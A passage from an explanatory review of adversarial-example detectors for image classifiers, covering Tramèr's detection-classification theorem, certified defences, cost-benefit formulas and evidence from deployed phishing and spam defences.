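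A classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so no CIFAR-10 model in the ranking can exceed 75.28% at 10/255. The claim for the Mahalanobis detector implies 81% at that budget. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results imply 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, which is also above anything in the ranking. The ranking tests Euclidean lengths only up to 0.5, so it provides no direct comparison for Miller and colleagues' detector.

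The same check applies to NeuroTrace, a newer detector that caught 89% of Auto-PGD images at a 1% false positive rate and a budget of 0.3. If its ResNet-20 misclassifies about 8% of clean images, as the ResNet-20 in Sun and colleagues' study did, the formula gives a robust accuracy of about 80%. A detector with that accuracy would yield a classifier with 80% accuracy at half that budget, 0.15 or about 38/255. The best classifier in the ranking does worse even at 8/255, so NeuroTrace's detection rate would almost certainly drop against an attacker who took the detector into account.

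Results for certified methods fit the theorem closely. A certified method guarantees mathematically, for each image, that no change within the budget can produce an accepted wrong answer, so its robust accuracy doesn't depend on how good the attack is. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector by other researchers reached 37% at twice that budget, 8/255. The classifier reached 33% at 8/255, and the detector 32% at 16/255. This is what one would expect if allowing rejection roughly doubles the budget a defence can withstand, though there are only two comparisons, both between the same classifier and detector.

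### Limits of the theorem

The classifier in the proof may be impossible to run. With a detector for attacks of 8/255, the classifier has to search all images within 4/255 of its input. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine whole-number levels, which makes up to about 10²⁹³¹ combinations. A cleverer search might quickly find an image the detector accepts, but it is not guaranteed to. A highly robust detector could therefore exist without providing a practical classifier.

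The proof's use of unlimited computing time weakens the comparison with existing classifiers only if such time would make robust classification easier. Tramèr argues that researchers know of no way to use it for this. The classifier in the proof needs no more training images than the detector, and the evidence so far suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. The argument is reasonable for current methods but doesn't prove that extra computation can't help.

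The theorem also assumes that the change is limited in size, as measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches don't fit this assumption. If an attacker changes a small square in one corner and the search then changes a small square in the opposite corner, no single patch of twice the size covers both changes. Claims about detecting patches therefore need a different standard of comparison.

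Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, drop the size limit and let the attacker submit any input. They compare detection with "mitigation", in which a defender may compute a new answer after seeing the input. For classification, they prove that detection is possible exactly when mitigation is, and converting one into the other doesn't require Tramèr's enormous search. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender flags an input whenever the new answer differs from the original model's. However, their mitigating defender may also flag inputs, so the result doesn't provide a classifier that always answers.

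Their method works because each image has only one correct label. Two correct answers to an open-ended request can differ, so a disagreement between models need not indicate an error. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, mitigation is possible but detection is not. The task is artificial, but it shows that an equivalence proved for classifiers need not hold for models that generate text or images.

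Tramèr's theorem has also helped in designing a defence. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, combined the option to reject images with a method that learns from the unlabelled test images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their system reached a robust accuracy of 73.9% in tests that included an adaptive attack. They compare this with 66.6% for the best classifier at the time, which couldn't reject images. Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover systems that learn from the test images, but its factor of two suggests a comparison at 4/255, where a classifier had already reached about 79% by 2021. By that standard the result is believable, but less of an advance than it first seems.

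### The case for detection against limited attackers

Many attackers know far less than the attacker in the theorem. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders normally have no access to a deployed model's gradients and that network intrusion detection systems don't answer their queries. A detector that fails against a fully informed attacker could still stop someone who downloads a standard attack and runs it on a public model. But secrecy gives only partial protection, since Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy fooled commercial vision-language models whose weights are not public.

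Detection can also increase the resources an attack requires. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that any attacker with enough resources can succeed eventually, so security measures should be judged by how much they increase the resources an attacker needs. In the PASA tests, the strongest adaptive attack took 28 seconds per image, about 430 times as long as ordinary PGD. Even so, that would hardly deter someone who needs only one successful image.

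Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 competition in which hiding the internals of phishing detectors slowed attackers but did not stop them, at least while the detectors returned exact scores. Contestants had to alter ten phishing web pages, without changing their appearance, so that the pages evaded seven detectors. They could not see inside the detectors but received a phishing probability for every page they submitted. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. One of these teams was a single person, who finished on the twelfth day with 608 queries.

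The alternative to detection is a classifier that resists attacks by itself, and this has costs too. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the errors of an ordinary classifier with those of a robust one. In their simplest model, every attack fools the ordinary classifier, and the robust one handles attacked images as well as clean ones. If p is the share of inputs that are attacks, A the ordinary classifier's accuracy and z the accuracy lost through robust training, the robust classifier makes fewer errors only if

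p · A > z

With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, robust training may cost at most 0.95 percentage points.

The actual loss of accuracy on clean images is usually larger. According to Bunzel, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier gets 93.6% of clean images right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary one. The robust classifier gets 75.28% of attacked images right, so attacks would have to make up more than about 7% of all images before it made fewer errors overall than the ordinary one. Few applications are likely to face that many attacks.

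A detector leaves the ordinary classifier in place, and its main cost is false alarms. Extending the same reasoning, a detector is worthwhile if

p · TPR · (cost of a successful attack) > (1 − p) · FPR · (cost of a false alarm)

If one image in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% is worth using only if a successful attack does more than about 10.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. This condition is easy to meet if an alarm only sends the image to a person for a brief check, but much harder if it stops a car. The true positive rate has to be the rate against the attackers who actually appear. It could be high if most of them use standard tools, and it would fall if they adapted.

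### Evidence from deployed systems

Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's defences against spam, which show how a detector could fit into a larger system. The first layer looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the fourth examines the content, for instance with an image classifier. A blocked user usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the first layer hinders the rapid, repeated queries that many attacks need. Facebook may respond to a suspicious post by removing it, banning the user, or waiting to see what happens. An attacker who can fool the image classifier therefore still has to get past the other layers.

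Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database to find out whether real attackers use adversarial images. In August 2022 the database held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides about the study, Apruzzese states that none was evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

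They then examined a security company's phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to compare web pages with the real sites they imitate. In July 2022, it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that imitated 40 commonly targeted sites, and it passed 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might have been adversarial. The attackers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, changed or removed company names, or misspelled words such as "password". These methods take little effort, and there was no sign that anyone had computed gradients.

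This is useful evidence about what some attackers do, but it could miss more sophisticated attacks because the researchers saw only pages about which the detector was uncertain. An attack that made the detector confident a phishing page was safe would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't prove how an attacker made a particular image. The data are from 2022, and AI tools may have made sophisticated attacks easier since then.

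*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on experience evaluating deployed systems, reports that unsophisticated attacks are more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. A detector trained on PGD images may fail to detect a blurred logo, because the blur is visible and follows none of the patterns the detector has learned.

A limited search of the research literature found no measurements from a deployed detector that identifies adversarial images by their internal features, though companies may use such detectors without publishing results. The systems at Facebook and the security company support the general case for layered defences and human review, but they don't show how well t-SNE maps, feature distances, attribution maps or neuron analysis would work against real attackers.
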